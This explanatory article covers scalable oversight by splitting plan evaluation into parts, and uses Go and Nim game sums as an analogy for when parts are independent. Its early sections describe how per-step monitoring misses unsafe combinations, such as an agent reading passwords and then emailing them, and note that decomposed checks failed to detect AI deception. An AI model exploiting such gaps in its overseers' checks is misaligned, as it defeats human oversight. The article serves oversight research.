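# When the evaluation of an AI plan can be split into independent parts, and when it cannot

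## What it means to judge a plan part by part

Part-by-part evaluation is a method of overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) systems when their work is too long or too difficult for a person to judge all at once. The person splits the work into pieces, has someone judge each piece, and combines the verdicts into a verdict on the whole. Researchers call the method task decomposition or factored cognition, among other names, and treat it as a branch of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot readily assess. Whether the method is sound for a given task depends largely on how the pieces affect one another.

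### Why an overseer may be unable to judge the whole

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out one step after another. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe what a person supervising an agent has to follow: reasoning traces, tool calls, revised plans and exchanges between modules, which arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and people who keep granting it stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. Some experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's stated plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

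In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading the usual log of steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

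A plan can be hard to evaluate for reasons other than its length. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that the work may be very technical, like machine code, or its effects may come late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some tasks "beyond human scale", including economic policy. One could judge a policy by waiting several years and looking at growth, but feedback that slow is a poor way to train an AI system.

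Some work is hard to judge because its standards are partly unwritten. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent makes many choices that could plausibly have gone another way. It must also follow rules that its instructions don't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then picking the most surprising one to analyse. A reviewer who only recomputed that statistic would find the arithmetic correct and would not see that the agent had broken the rule.

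### The terms, and a plan to apply them to

A *plan* is a set of actions, proposed or under way, that an AI system takes to reach a goal. The *overseer* is the person or trusted system that decides whether the plan may go ahead or what score it gets. A *part* is a piece of a plan, question or task that someone judges on its own. Many papers call it a "subtask" or "subclaim". A *local check* is a judgement of one part made without looking at the others. The *combination rule* turns the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole, and the most common rule is "safe if every part is safe".

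Take an invented case. A hospital asks an AI system to move its patient records from an old store to a new one, and the system proposes a plan in six parts:

1. copy the records to the new store;
2. shorten the time for which the hospital keeps backups;
3. delete the old store;
4. restart the database;
5. switch staff logins to the new system;
6. rewrite the staff guide.

An overseer working part by part might ask a database engineer to review the copying, whoever manages staff accounts to review the logins, and a ward manager to review the guide. The overseer would then find reviewers for the remaining parts and approve the plan if nobody objects. Each reviewer's answer is a local check, and "approve if nobody objects" is the combination rule.

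An *interaction* occurs when the right verdict on one part of a plan, or that part's contribution to the whole, depends on what happens in another part. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that plans to turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe given the initial state of the kitchen, but together they may start a fire.

Reading an internal document is harmless on its own, and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email may have leaked them. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines this pattern as a run in which safe(*a*ₜ | contextₜ) is true for every action *a*ₜ, but the run as a whole violates a safety requirement. The check can take an action's immediate context into account, but it can still miss the leak if that context doesn't include the agent opening the document.

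### Splitting the work and splitting the evaluation

The claim that a job divides into pieces is separate from the claim that we can judge it in pieces. Either can be true without the other, but they are easy to confuse.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) describes an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The work divides into three routines: ask one guest for preferences, find a restaurant that suits everybody, and confirm a table. A good program asks all the guests, finds a restaurant that suits them all, and books once. A bad program uses the same routines but books a table at every restaurant any guest mentions before looking for one that suits everybody. Someone who inspected the routines one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them and could not tell which program would use them.

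In the opposite case, one author has to produce the work as a whole, but others can help assess it. Leike and colleagues give the example of a fantasy novel. One agent writes it, while assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and comment on the flow of the prose, and the human user draws on these reports to score the book. The course notes *AGISF Week 4* make a similar point more generally. Their author doubts that small contributions from people who cannot see the big picture will always add up to the solution of a hard problem, and cites the 1999 online chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs coordinated by strong players. But the author still expects splitting up the work to be useful for verifying the output of systems with roughly human ability.

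Training blurs the distinction further. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, people split questions into parts only to generate training examples. The trained system may solve the task in a completely different way, treating the problem as a whole, so the parts people judged during training need not correspond to anything the system later does.

### Three proposals from 2018

Three schemes for supervising work that people cannot judge on their own appeared in the same year. In amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of an AI system, and uses their replies to answer the original question. The system then learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

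Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, starts with a reward model, which learns to imitate a user's judgement and scores an agent's behaviour during training. When the user cannot judge the behaviour alone, agents that have already learned narrower tasks help evaluate it by summarising material or solving subproblems that the user has separated out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each debater gains by pointing the judge to a weak point in the other's case, so the judge may have to evaluate only one small part of a very large argument.

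None of the three methods is finished. Li and colleagues published a new set of rules for debate in October 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to the training of models and leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic score, for later work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a method similar to amplification, breaking a user's vague request into a tree of small decisions for the user to make before the system acts. A review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), compares debate and recursive reward modelling with a method that scores each step of a model's reasoning, and concludes that it is too early to rank them for agents in real use. Scoring steps works well in mathematics, where a step often has an answer that can be checked immediately, but open-ended agent work often has no such answers.

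### What every such scheme has to assume

These schemes differ considerably, but they make the same three assumptions as the simple version, in which six people each review one part of the hospital's plan. They assume that each judge is right about their part, that the rule for combining the judgments is correct, and that nothing important depends on how the parts interact.

The parts of a plan are sometimes easy to judge correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The claim splits into *J* requirements about speakers and rooms, and the organiser can check any one of them against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*. The steps of an argument can be harder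 to judge separately. In a 2020 experiment that the paper recounts, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Help from an AI can make human judgments less accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong, where a human check matters most. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini model split questions into subtasks and fill in the answers it was confident of, leaving the rest to human raters. Majority answers from panels of three raters were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. On the questions Gemini got wrong, though, accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. The raters who had help were mostly reviewing answers rather than supplying them; on one dataset, Gemini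 had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to the two conditions at random, so the figures do not prove that the help caused the lower accuracy. They are consistent with the concern that a check of one part of a problem will repeat an AI's mistakes if it relies on the AI's answer.

For the combination rule there is an exact definition. Li and colleagues write *x* for the whole question, *y*₁, …, *y*_q for the parts, and *L* for the function that gives the correct yes-or-no answer to any of them. A rule *M* is correct for a given split if

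*M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *L*(*x*) whenever *z*ᵢ = *L*(*y*ᵢ) for every *i*.

The rule for combining the answers must give the correct answer to the whole whenever the answers to all the parts are correct. One such rule is the logical AND, which accepts a claim if every supporting claim is true. Another is the majority vote, which works when a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. AND would reject that assumption if one paper didn't support it, and a majority vote on safety would approve a plan with two dangerous parts out of six. Sometimes no formula is available. When Christiano and colleagues compare two designs for a public transit system, the person who combines the answers to the subquestions has to decide how to weigh usefulness, cost and risk against each other.

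Judging each part separately can still miss problems that lie between the parts. One risk is leaving something out. Leike and colleagues require the split to be exhaustive, because an agent in training may change any unassessed aspect arbitrarily. But a complete list is not enough, since the plan with the burner and the napkins fails even though no step is missing.

A more sophisticated formula will not always help either. The good and bad restaurant programs contain the same three routines, so the local checks return the same verdicts for both. Any rule that uses only those verdicts must approve both programs or reject both, so it will be wrong about one of them. The rule of Li and colleagues also takes the question and the list of parts as input, and it can refuse a split. They require that people can easily verify that the splits it accepts are valid, so someone still has to check how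 the parts fit together.

Mai and colleagues call the hope that good parts will make a good whole the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis. They expect it to hold to some extent and want researchers to measure how far. It cannot hold everywhere, because Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group.

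Splitting a task can also leave out the very question that needs answering. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 191 questions on which an OpenAI model had low confidence, had the model divide them into subtasks, and gave people the subtasks on which it was least confident. Compared with people who had no help, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual search questions, 25 on reading comprehension and 18 on very hard exam questions. It did not change on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers attribute this to the subtasks covering what a conversation was about, while nobody was asked to judge whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. Each set on which accuracy rose had only about thirty questions or fewer, so the exact sizes of the gains are unreliable, but the contrast is what one would expect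 if the factual questions could be split into independent parts and the deception questions could not. Shi and colleagues review this result among others and conclude that which tasks split usefully "remains open".

### Why games are a useful comparison

Irving and colleagues point out that people much weaker than AlphaZero, a champion-level Go program, can't judge one of its moves, but if two copies of it play the game to the end, a novice can tell which copy won by counting the score.

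Late in a game of Go, walls of secure stones divide the board into regions, and except in some special situations, a move in one region doesn't affect the others. This independence has an exact definition in combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of two-player games without chance or hidden information. A *sum* of games is several games played side by side, where each move is made in exactly one of them. Whether a position is such a sum follows from the rules, so a player can prove that two regions are independent instead of guessing.

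The theory also has exact results on what follows from independence. Knowing who would win each region on its own does not, in general, tell you who wins the sum, because even when the regions don't touch, a player can move in only one of them per turn.

These theorems are about games, so applying them to AI oversight relies on an analogy, which is only as good as the similarity between the plan and the game. The rules of Go determine everything a stone can affect, but there is no complete list of what a hospital's computers can affect. A game also has an opponent who replies after every move, whereas an agent may carry out all six parts of its plan before anyone responds.

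## Games that are the sum of independent regions

Combinatorial game theory, which John Conway founded in the 1970s, gives exact rules for working out who wins a position made of separate parts. The two players are called Left and Right, and play always ends. Under the usual convention, called normal play, a player who has no legal move on their turn loses.

### Sums and outcomes

Schleicher and Stoll, in *An Introduction to Conway's Games and Numbers*, describe a game by nothing more than the moves it allows. The positions a player can reach in one move are that player's *options*, and the notation lists them on either side of a bar:

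*G* = {Left's options | Right's options}

Each option is itself a game, written in the same way. In the simplest game, 0 = { | }, neither player can move. The game 1 = {0 | } gives Left one free move, and −1 = { | 0} gives Right one free move. The game ∗ = {0 | 0}, pronounced "star", has a single move, which either player can take.

If both players play as well as possible, every game has one of four outcomes.

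| Who wins | Notation | Simplest example |
|---|---|---|
| Left, whoever starts | *G* > 0 | 1 |
| Right, whoever starts | *G* < 0 | −1 |
| The player who moves second | *G* = 0 | 0 |
| The player who moves first | *G* ∥ 0 | ∗ |

Theorem of the Day's *Playing Several Games at Once* quotes Conway's picture of a sum as a "simultaneous display", in which each game has its own table. A player may answer a move at the same table or at another one, and whoever cannot move at any table loses. In the notation,

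*G* + *H* = {*G*ᴸ + *H*, *G* + *H*ᴸ | *G*ᴿ + *H*, *G* + *H*ᴿ},

where *G*ᴸ stands for each of Left's options in *G*, and *G*ᴿ for each of Right's. Every move changes one game and leaves the other exactly as it was, and that is all independence means here.

The outcome of a sum sometimes follows from the outcomes of its parts. If Left can win both *G* and *H* when moving second, then Left can also win *G* + *H* when moving second, by answering each of Right's moves in the same game where Right made it. Adding a game that whoever moves second can win never changes the outcome of the original game.

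Schleicher and Stoll point out that if the first player wins each of two games, their sum can have any of the four outcomes. In ∗ + ∗ the second player wins, since there are exactly two moves to make. In {3 | −1}, Left's move gives Left three free moves, and Right's move gives Right one. Whoever starts wins a single copy of this game. With two copies, each player gets to move in one, so Left ends up 3 − 1 = 2 moves ahead and wins no matter who starts. *Games as recursive coalgebras* (2025) also notes that the outcomes of separate games are not generally enough to determine the outcome of their sum.

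### When one game can replace another

Under the theory's definition of equality, as given in *A number game reconciliation* (Kant and Larsson, 2025), two games *G* and *H* are equal if, for every game *X*, the sums *G* + *X* and *H* + *X* have the same outcome. Either game can then replace the other in any sum without changing who wins.

This is a stronger condition than having the same outcome. Left wins both the game 1 and the game 2 no matter who moves first, but 1 − 1 is a win for whoever moves second, while 2 − 1 is still a win for Left.

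We can check this definition by analyzing one game, even though it covers infinitely many games *X*. Let −*H* be *H* with the two players' moves swapped, and write *G* − *H* for *G* + (−*H*). Then *G* and *H* are equal exactly when the second player wins *G* − *H*.

Two games *G* and *H* are interchangeable in every sum exactly when the second player wins *G* − *H*. The second player wins *H* − *H* by answering each move in one copy with the same move in the other. Schleicher and Stoll compare this to playing a grandmaster on two boards at once, White on one and Black on the other, which guarantees at least one win if draws are impossible. Adding or removing a game that the second player wins doesn't change the outcome of a sum. So *G* + *X* has the same outcome as *G* + *X* + (*H* − *H*), which can be regrouped as (*H* + *X*) + (*G* − *H*). If the second player also wins *G* − *H*, removing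 it shows that *G* + *X* and *H* + *X* have the same outcome, whatever *X* is. Conversely, if *G* and *H* are interchangeable in every sum, then *G* − *H* has the same outcome as *H* − *H*, so the second player wins it.

An analyst can therefore work out a region once and reuse the result in any sum. The analyst can also simplify the result by deleting moves that are never better than another available move and skipping past moves that the opponent can immediately reverse. For finite games, this always ends in the same simplest form, whatever order the analyst works in. Kant and Larsson call it the canonical form and note that it is also called the *game value*. For example, the sum 1 + (−1), written out in full, is {−1 | 1}, which simplifies to the value 0.

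Separate regions are not enough for a local result to carry over to the whole game, because it also depends on how the game decides the winner. If the player who makes the last move loses instead of winning, the copying argument fails even though the tables are still separate. Schleicher and Stoll report that under this rule, two games in which both players always have the same moves, and which contain no reversible moves, are interchangeable only if they have identical form. For any other pair of such games, there is a third game that produces different outcomes when added to each.

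### Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Each heap is a separate game, so Nim is a sum of independent games from the first move.

The first player wins a single heap by taking all of it. With several heaps, the winner can be found by writing their sizes in binary and adding them without carrying, so that two 1s in a column make 0. The second player wins if the total is 0, and the first player wins otherwise.

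| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 2, so the first player wins by bringing it to 0. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the twos column, so the only winning move is to flip that digit. The player does this by removing two objects from that heap, which leaves 1, 4 and 5.

The opponent must now change exactly one row, which makes the total nonzero, and the first player can always return it to 0. Suppose the opponent cuts the heap of 5 to 2. The heaps are now 1, 4 and 2, and the total is 7. The only winning reply is in a different heap, cutting the 4 to 3.

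The first player wins the position with heaps of 3, 4 and 5 but loses the one with heaps of 1, 4 and 5, even though in both positions the first player would win each heap if it were the only one. As with the two restaurant-booking programs, no rule that receives only the separate verdicts can distinguish the two positions. In Nim, though, reporting the size of each heap instead of who wins it solves the problem.

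The remedy works for every finite game in which both players always have the same moves. Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy showed in the 1930s that each such game equals a single Nim heap. The heap's size is the smallest whole number missing from the heap sizes of the game's options, so a game whose options equal heaps of 0, 1 and 3 equals a heap of 2. *Indecomposable combinatorial games* (Fisher, McKay and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure of analysing each component separately and then using rules or good heuristics to choose where to play. Go needs more complex values because Black and White have different moves available.

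### Cutting up a Go board

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move, but a connected block of them comes off the board when it has no empty point next to it. At the end, the players count the empty points they have surrounded, and under Japanese rules they also count prisoners. The ko rule prevents players from repeating a capture forever, and it complicates the theory.

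Müller (1995), in *Computer Go as a Sum of Local Games*, proposed treating the regions that are still open late in a game as a sum. Müller and Gasser (1996), in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, describe a program that does this in six steps:

1. Find the stones and territories that are certain to survive, and divide the rest of the board into areas that these safe stones separate.
2. For each area, build a tree of the possible moves there.
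3. Score the positions where the tree ends, counting points for Black as positive and points for White as negative.
4. Turn each tree into a game value, and simplify it.
5. Add the values, together with the territory that is already secure. In their example Black has six safe points and White has four, which contributes 2, and there are seven contested areas.
6. Find a move that is optimal in the sum, and play it.

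Every step after the first relies on the boundaries, because the safe stones between areas prevent a move in one area from changing the possible moves or the score in another. Müller and Gasser find the boundaries by extending D. B. Benson's algorithm, which identifies blocks that the opponent could not capture even if their owner never replied. Müller notes in *Playing it Safe* that inspecting a position is not generally enough to prove that stones are safe, so a program has to search.

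If the program cannot show that some stones are safe, it treats them as contested, and they may join two neighbouring areas into one. Müller and Gasser complain that their strict rules often produce large areas for this reason. The search then takes longer, but the answer is still exact. An overseer could similarly judge together any parts of a plan that nobody has shown to be separate, though this is only an analogy.

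### Why a local tree contains several moves in a row

The local tree for a region of a Go board has to include consecutive moves by the same player, even though players alternate in ordinary Go. The opponent may answer a move in the region by playing somewhere else, and the first player can then move in the region again. An analysis that considers only alternating moves inside the region gives wrong results.

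Müller and Gasser work through a small region with the value

{{0 | −2} | −3}.

If White moves first, White gains 3 points. If Black moves first, the region becomes {0 | −2}. White then gets 2 points by replying there, or none if Black moves there again.

A search that only alternates turns would find a score of −2 when Black starts and −3 when White starts. It would find the same scores for the simpler region {−2 | −3}, which has no second Black move worth making. We can place each region next to a third, {1 | 0}, where Black can gain a point by moving first, and let Black start.

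With the simple region, Black scores −2 in total wherever Black plays first, because each player gets the better result in one of the two places. With the real region, Black should play there first. If White replies, the region is settled at −2, and Black takes the point next door for a total of −1. If White plays next door instead, Black moves again in the first region and the total is 0. White's best choice is to reply, so Black scores −1, one point more than with the simple region. Black loses that extra point by playing next door first, because White can then reduce the other region to −3.

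Local minimax search, in which the players alternate best moves, gives the same result for the two regions, even though they call for different play. This is what Müller means when he says, in his slides for *Decomposition Search*, that local minimax search is not enough to find the best sequence for the whole board.

Something loosely similar can happen in the hospital's plan. An engineer might approve copying the records on the assumption that staff will react to an error before the agent copies the next batch. If the staff are busy with the new logins, the agent can copy several batches in a row, a case the engineer's check did not cover. This can happen even if the two jobs use different data, as long as they need the same people's attention.

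Once it has the values, the program chooses a move by comparing the *incentives* of the available moves, meaning how much each one improves the position for the player who makes it (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KataGo*). Incentives can't always be ranked, because one move may be better in some surroundings and worse in others. If one move's incentive is at least as good as every other, which often happens in Go endgames, the program plays that move without searching further. Otherwise it searches among the moves it has not ruled out.

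### How much work the division saves

The standard exact method, alpha-beta search, explores alternating moves on the whole board and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Müller compared it with his own method, decomposition search, on one endgame with six regions. He started with only one region open, then opened the others one at a time.

| Open regions | Contested points | Positions, decomposition search | Positions, alpha-beta |
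|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 39 |
| 2 | 7 | 26 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 | 5,905 |
| 4 | 16 | 42 | 1,097,589 |
| 5 | 18 | 45 | 10,243,613 |
| 6 | 20 | 48 | 463,941,123 |

The sixth region, which has only two contested points, added three positions to the local searches but made the full-board search about 45 times larger. A full-board search must consider every way of interleaving the moves in different regions, whereas decomposition search examines each region once and uses the arithmetic of game values to account for the interleaving. Its search time still grows exponentially with the size of the individual regions, but not with the size of the whole problem.

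Searching even one region can take a lot of computation. Müller and Gasser estimate that a region of *n* points allows roughly 2ⁿ*n*! sequences of moves, which for ten points is about 3.7 billion. But each point can only be black, white or empty, so ten points have at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements, and a program that stores its results for the arrangements it has already examined avoids most of the work. A move may also split a region into smaller independent ones, which the program then solves separately. Kishimoto and Müller later developed this idea of splitting a problem during a search, and applied it to determining whether a group of stones can form an eye, an enclosed space that helps the group survive.

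The largest example in *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 1999) is a problem from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book on the mathematics of Go. It has 89 contested points in 29 regions on a full-size board, and the optimal solution is 62 moves long. Decomposition search solved it in 1.1 seconds after generating 420 positions. The local searches took only 0.4 seconds of that, so counts of positions understate the total work, which also includes finding the boundaries, adding the values and choosing the moves. By contrast, Müller reports that alpha-beta search already became impractical with about 15 moves left to play.

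These puzzles, however, were designed to split into independent regions. In his slides, Müller answers both yes and no to the question of whether they are "really Go". The local situations are realistic, but every territory is completely safe, every region is fully independent and there is almost no ko. In a real game, endgame calculation overlaps with fights that are still going on. Even some of the published problems were not separate enough for the solver to handle the areas one by one, so Husna and Müller describe modified versions with the same local values but with safe stones clearly marking off each area. The method's speed is therefore evidence of what one can do after establishing independence, but it is little evidence of how often independence occurs.

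When no boundaries divide the board, exact solving is limited to much smaller problems. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports exact results for whole boards, but its "large-board" tests use boards of at most 30 points, compared with 361 on a full-size board. The comparison with late endgames is rough, since an open board contains far more possibilities per point.

### Exact local answers against a strong player

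Husna and Müller used the exact solver to test KataGo, which was the strongest open-source Go program available at the time and is based on the same learning method as AlphaZero. They gave it 22 of Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. With its stronger network and a short search, KataGo chose a correct move 73.6% of the time on the original problems and 77.3% on the modified ones.

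KataGo did better in matches against the solver, though most of these started from easier positions. It kept its win in 90.8% of the games from one set of positions and in all the games from another. Searching longer did not reliably correct its mistakes. In one problem it chose a winning move after a short search but a losing one after a longer search. Husna and Müller found errors even in some simple endgames, particularly those with long corridors of similar value, where KataGo often chose a capture worth slightly less than the best move.

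These results are dated, since they come from a 2024 conference paper and one version of KataGo, but they are still a clear example of a narrow checker correcting a much stronger general player. The solver could not have played the opening or the middle of a game. It was right about the endgames because it had proved that the regions were separate and had the exact value of each. Overseers would like to be able to correct a capable AI system in the same way, but the analogy helps them only if they can prove that the parts of a real plan are separate and find the exact value of each part.

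A correct local answer can also address too narrow a question. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive by identifying the zone of the board that matters to the proof and ignoring patterns outside it. In one problem, two solvers found different moves that saved Black's group. One solver's move gave up two stones and kept a smaller territory. That solver needed about a ninth as many search steps as the other, and its proof was valid, but the textbook lists the move as a failure. A player who needs the points would also want to know how much territory survives.

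### The price of an answer that works everywhere

A game value contains everything about a region that could matter in any sum, and it can be enormous. *A Search-based Approach for Solving Sum Games* (Müller, 2025) gives the example of NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. For an empty strip of 16 points, the standard software took several minutes to compute the canonical form, which had 1,201,194 final positions. A specialised solver that only determined the winner took less than 30 milliseconds.

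Müller's group has since built a general program on this principle. *MCGS* (Folkersen, Du and Müller, 2025) describes a solver that splits a position into subgames but avoids computing their full values. It simplifies the sum where doing so takes little computation, for example by replacing Nim heaps of 3 and 2 with a single heap of 1, and by removing any subgame known to be a win for the second player. Then it searches what is left. On the same NoGo strip, it found the winner in about 1.6 seconds, against almost 8 minutes for the standard software. However, the result is less general because it gives only the winner of that particular sum, and combining a subgame with different ones would require a new search.

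The program can also look up small subgames in a database that stores only their outcomes. This made the search faster, but the benefit shrank as positions became larger and contained more subgames. Folkersen and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that outcomes alone may provide too little information.

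## Why one number per region is not enough

A region's game value is exact but can be enormous. The score that good play in the region would produce is a single number, but adding these scores can give the wrong total even when the regions are independent. Take the regions {4 | −4} and {3 | −3}, where whoever moves first in a region collects its points. If Left moves first, {4 | −4} on its own is worth 4 and {3 | −3} is worth 3. Together they are worth 1, not 7, because Left takes the 4 and Right then takes the 3. Each separate score is calculated with Left moving first, but Left can make only one move before Right replies.

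### Stops, mean and temperature

Game theorists call these local scores stops. The *Left stop* of a region *G*, written LS(*G*), is the score when the players alternate best moves there and Left starts. The *Right stop*, RS(*G*), is the score when Right starts. If *G* is already a number, both stops equal that number. Otherwise

LS(*G*) = the largest RS(*G*ᴸ), and RS(*G*) = the smallest LS(*G*ᴿ).

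*Temperatures of Robin Hood* (2025) describes the Left stop in terms of moves instead of points, as the most free moves that Left can guarantee by moving first.

Even both stops together don't determine how urgent it is to move in a region. Huntemann, Nowakowski and dos Santos (2019), in *Bounding Game Temperature Using Confusion Intervals*, compare {1 | −1} with {{10 | 1} | −1}. Both have a Left stop of 1 and a Right stop of −1. In {{10 | 1} | −1}, though, Left threatens to collect 10 by moving, so Right has to answer at once. Left gets the point and keeps the next turn, so it is more urgent to move there. Go players call a move like Left's *sente*.

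Two other numbers capture part of this. The *mean* of a region is its average worth when there are many copies of it:

mean(*G*) = the limit of LS(*nG*)/*n* as *n* grows, where *nG* is *n* copies of *G* side by side.

Yedwab (1985), in *On Playing Well in a Sum of Games*, calculates the average score per copy when many copies of {{20 | 0} | −40} are played together. Left turns half the copies into {20 | 0}, and Right turns the other half into −40. The players then split the {20 | 0} copies, so a quarter of all copies end at 20 and a quarter at 0. The average is −20 + 5 + 0 = −15, although a single copy can only end at 20, 0 or −40.

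The *temperature* measures how much it is worth to move first. Suppose each player has to pay the other *t* points for every move. The temperature is the highest *t* at which the players are still willing to start. In a region {*a* | *b*} with *a* greater than *b*, known as a switch, the score is *a* − *t* if Left starts and *b* + *t* if Right does. The two are equal when

*t* = (*a* − *b*)/2, and both are then (*a* + *b*)/2.

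The mean of a switch is halfway between its two scores, and its temperature is half the difference between them. {4 | −4} has mean 0 and temperature 4, and {3 | −3} has mean 0 and temperature 3. For deeper regions, we repeat the calculation from the ends of the tree upwards. {1 | −1} has mean 0 and temperature 1, while {{10 | 1} | −1} has mean 1 and temperature 2. The two Go regions with the same local minimax results also differ in mean and temperature: {−2 | −3} has mean −2½ and temperature ½, and {{0 | −2} | −3} has mean −2 and temperature 1.

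### An approximate split with a known error

The mean of a sum of regions is always the sum of their means, but stops do not always add in this way. *Foundations of Temperature Theory* (2020) proves in detail that taxing every move in a sum has the same effect as taxing each region separately and adding the results. Means therefore add, because each region is worth exactly its mean when the tax is high enough.

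In ordinary play nobody pays a tax, so the sum of the means is only an estimate of the score. Hanner (1959), in *Mean Play of Sums of Positional Games*, showed how wrong it can be. If *T* is the highest temperature among the regions and Left starts, then

sum of means ≤ final score ≤ sum of means + *T*.

If Right starts, the score is instead at most *T* below the sum of the means. For {4 | −4} and {3 | −3}, if Left starts, the score must lie between 0 and 4, and it is 1.

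The upper limit comes from a strategy in which Right always checks the region where Left has just moved. If Left's move has made that region hotter than *T*, Right replies there with the move that would be best if every move carried a penalty of *T* points. After these two moves, the sum of the means is no higher than it was at the start. If the region is no hotter than *T*, the sum of the means is at most *T* above its starting level, and it is Right's turn. The player to move can always do at least as well as the mean, so Right can stop the score from going any higher. In the example, Left takes 4 points and raises the sum of the means from 0 to 4, and Right then brings the score down to 1. A similar strategy for Left gives the lower limit.

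The error does not grow with the number of regions. Yedwab compares Hanner's limits with earlier ones by Milnor, which use only the stops, for sums of two, three and four games:

| Games in the sum | Score when Left starts, from stops | Score when Left starts, from means and temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 to 50 | 5 to 35 |
| 3 | 10 to 85 | 20 to 50 |
| 4 | 0 to 100 | 25 to 55 |

The range from the stops gets wider with every added game, while the other range stays 30 points wide because the hottest game has a temperature of 30. Yedwab also proved that the second-highest temperature is enough to set the width of the range. For {4 | −4} and {3 | −3}, this narrows the range to between 1 and 4.

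We can analyse each region alone, add the results, and know the largest possible error in advance, which is about as good as an approximate split can get. If the means add up to more than *T*, Left finishes ahead whoever starts, and we don't need to work out the exact score. Müller and Gasser point out that human experts often reason this way in tournaments, where proving a win by half a point is much easier than finding perfect play.

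The guarantee depends on knowing the highest temperature a region can have. In Domineering, a game of placing dominoes on a grid, researchers long conjectured that no position had a temperature above 2. Huntemann, McKay and Tennenhouse (2026), in *PArcK trees can get as hot as you want*, report that an AI-assisted search has found one with temperature 33/16. They also prove that a generalisation of the game, played on coloured graphs, has no maximum temperature, so a player of that game has to examine the actual regions before putting any limit on the error.

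### The best move depends on the other regions

Moving in the hottest region is usually a good choice, but not always. Yedwab gives an example with three regions and Left to move:

- *A* = {{56 | 0} | −60}, with temperature 44;
- *B* = {{34 | 0} | −70}, with temperature 43½;
- *C* = {{32 | 0} | −24}, with temperature 20.

Left should start in *A* if the board contains only *A* and *B*, or only *A* and *C*. If all three are present, Left should start in *B*.

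Suppose Left starts in *A* anyway and threatens to take 56. Right ignores the threat and moves in *B*, which loses Left 70 points. Left can then take the 56, but Right gets 24 points in *C*, for a total of −38. If Left starts in *B*, Right's best reply is to move in *A* for 60 points. Left answers with a threat in *C*, so two threats are open. Right can cancel only the one worth 34, and Left collects 32, for a total of −28.

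Choosing the hottest region was therefore a 10-point mistake. No fixed ranking of the regions could have prevented it, because adding *C* reverses the order of *A* and *B*. To always choose correctly, a player has to know more about each region than its priority.

### Hard sums of easy games

Results about computation suggest that a longer report on each region would not always make the reports easy to combine. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, for example with its square or cube. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. If an algorithm could solve a PSPACE-hard problem in polynomial time, then P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal PSPACE. Most researchers doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved it either way.

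Morris (1981) proved in *Playing disjunctive sums is polynomial space complete* that finding the best play in a sum of small games is PSPACE-hard. Yedwab showed that this remains true when no game in the sum lasts more than two moves. David Moews proved that sums of even simpler games, of the form {*a* | {*b* | *c*}}, are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

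A simpler proof in Yedwab's thesis, for NP-hardness, makes the source of the difficulty visible. For each number *x* in a list, the sum contains a pair of regions,

{{*x* | −*x*} | −*A*} and {0 | −*A*},

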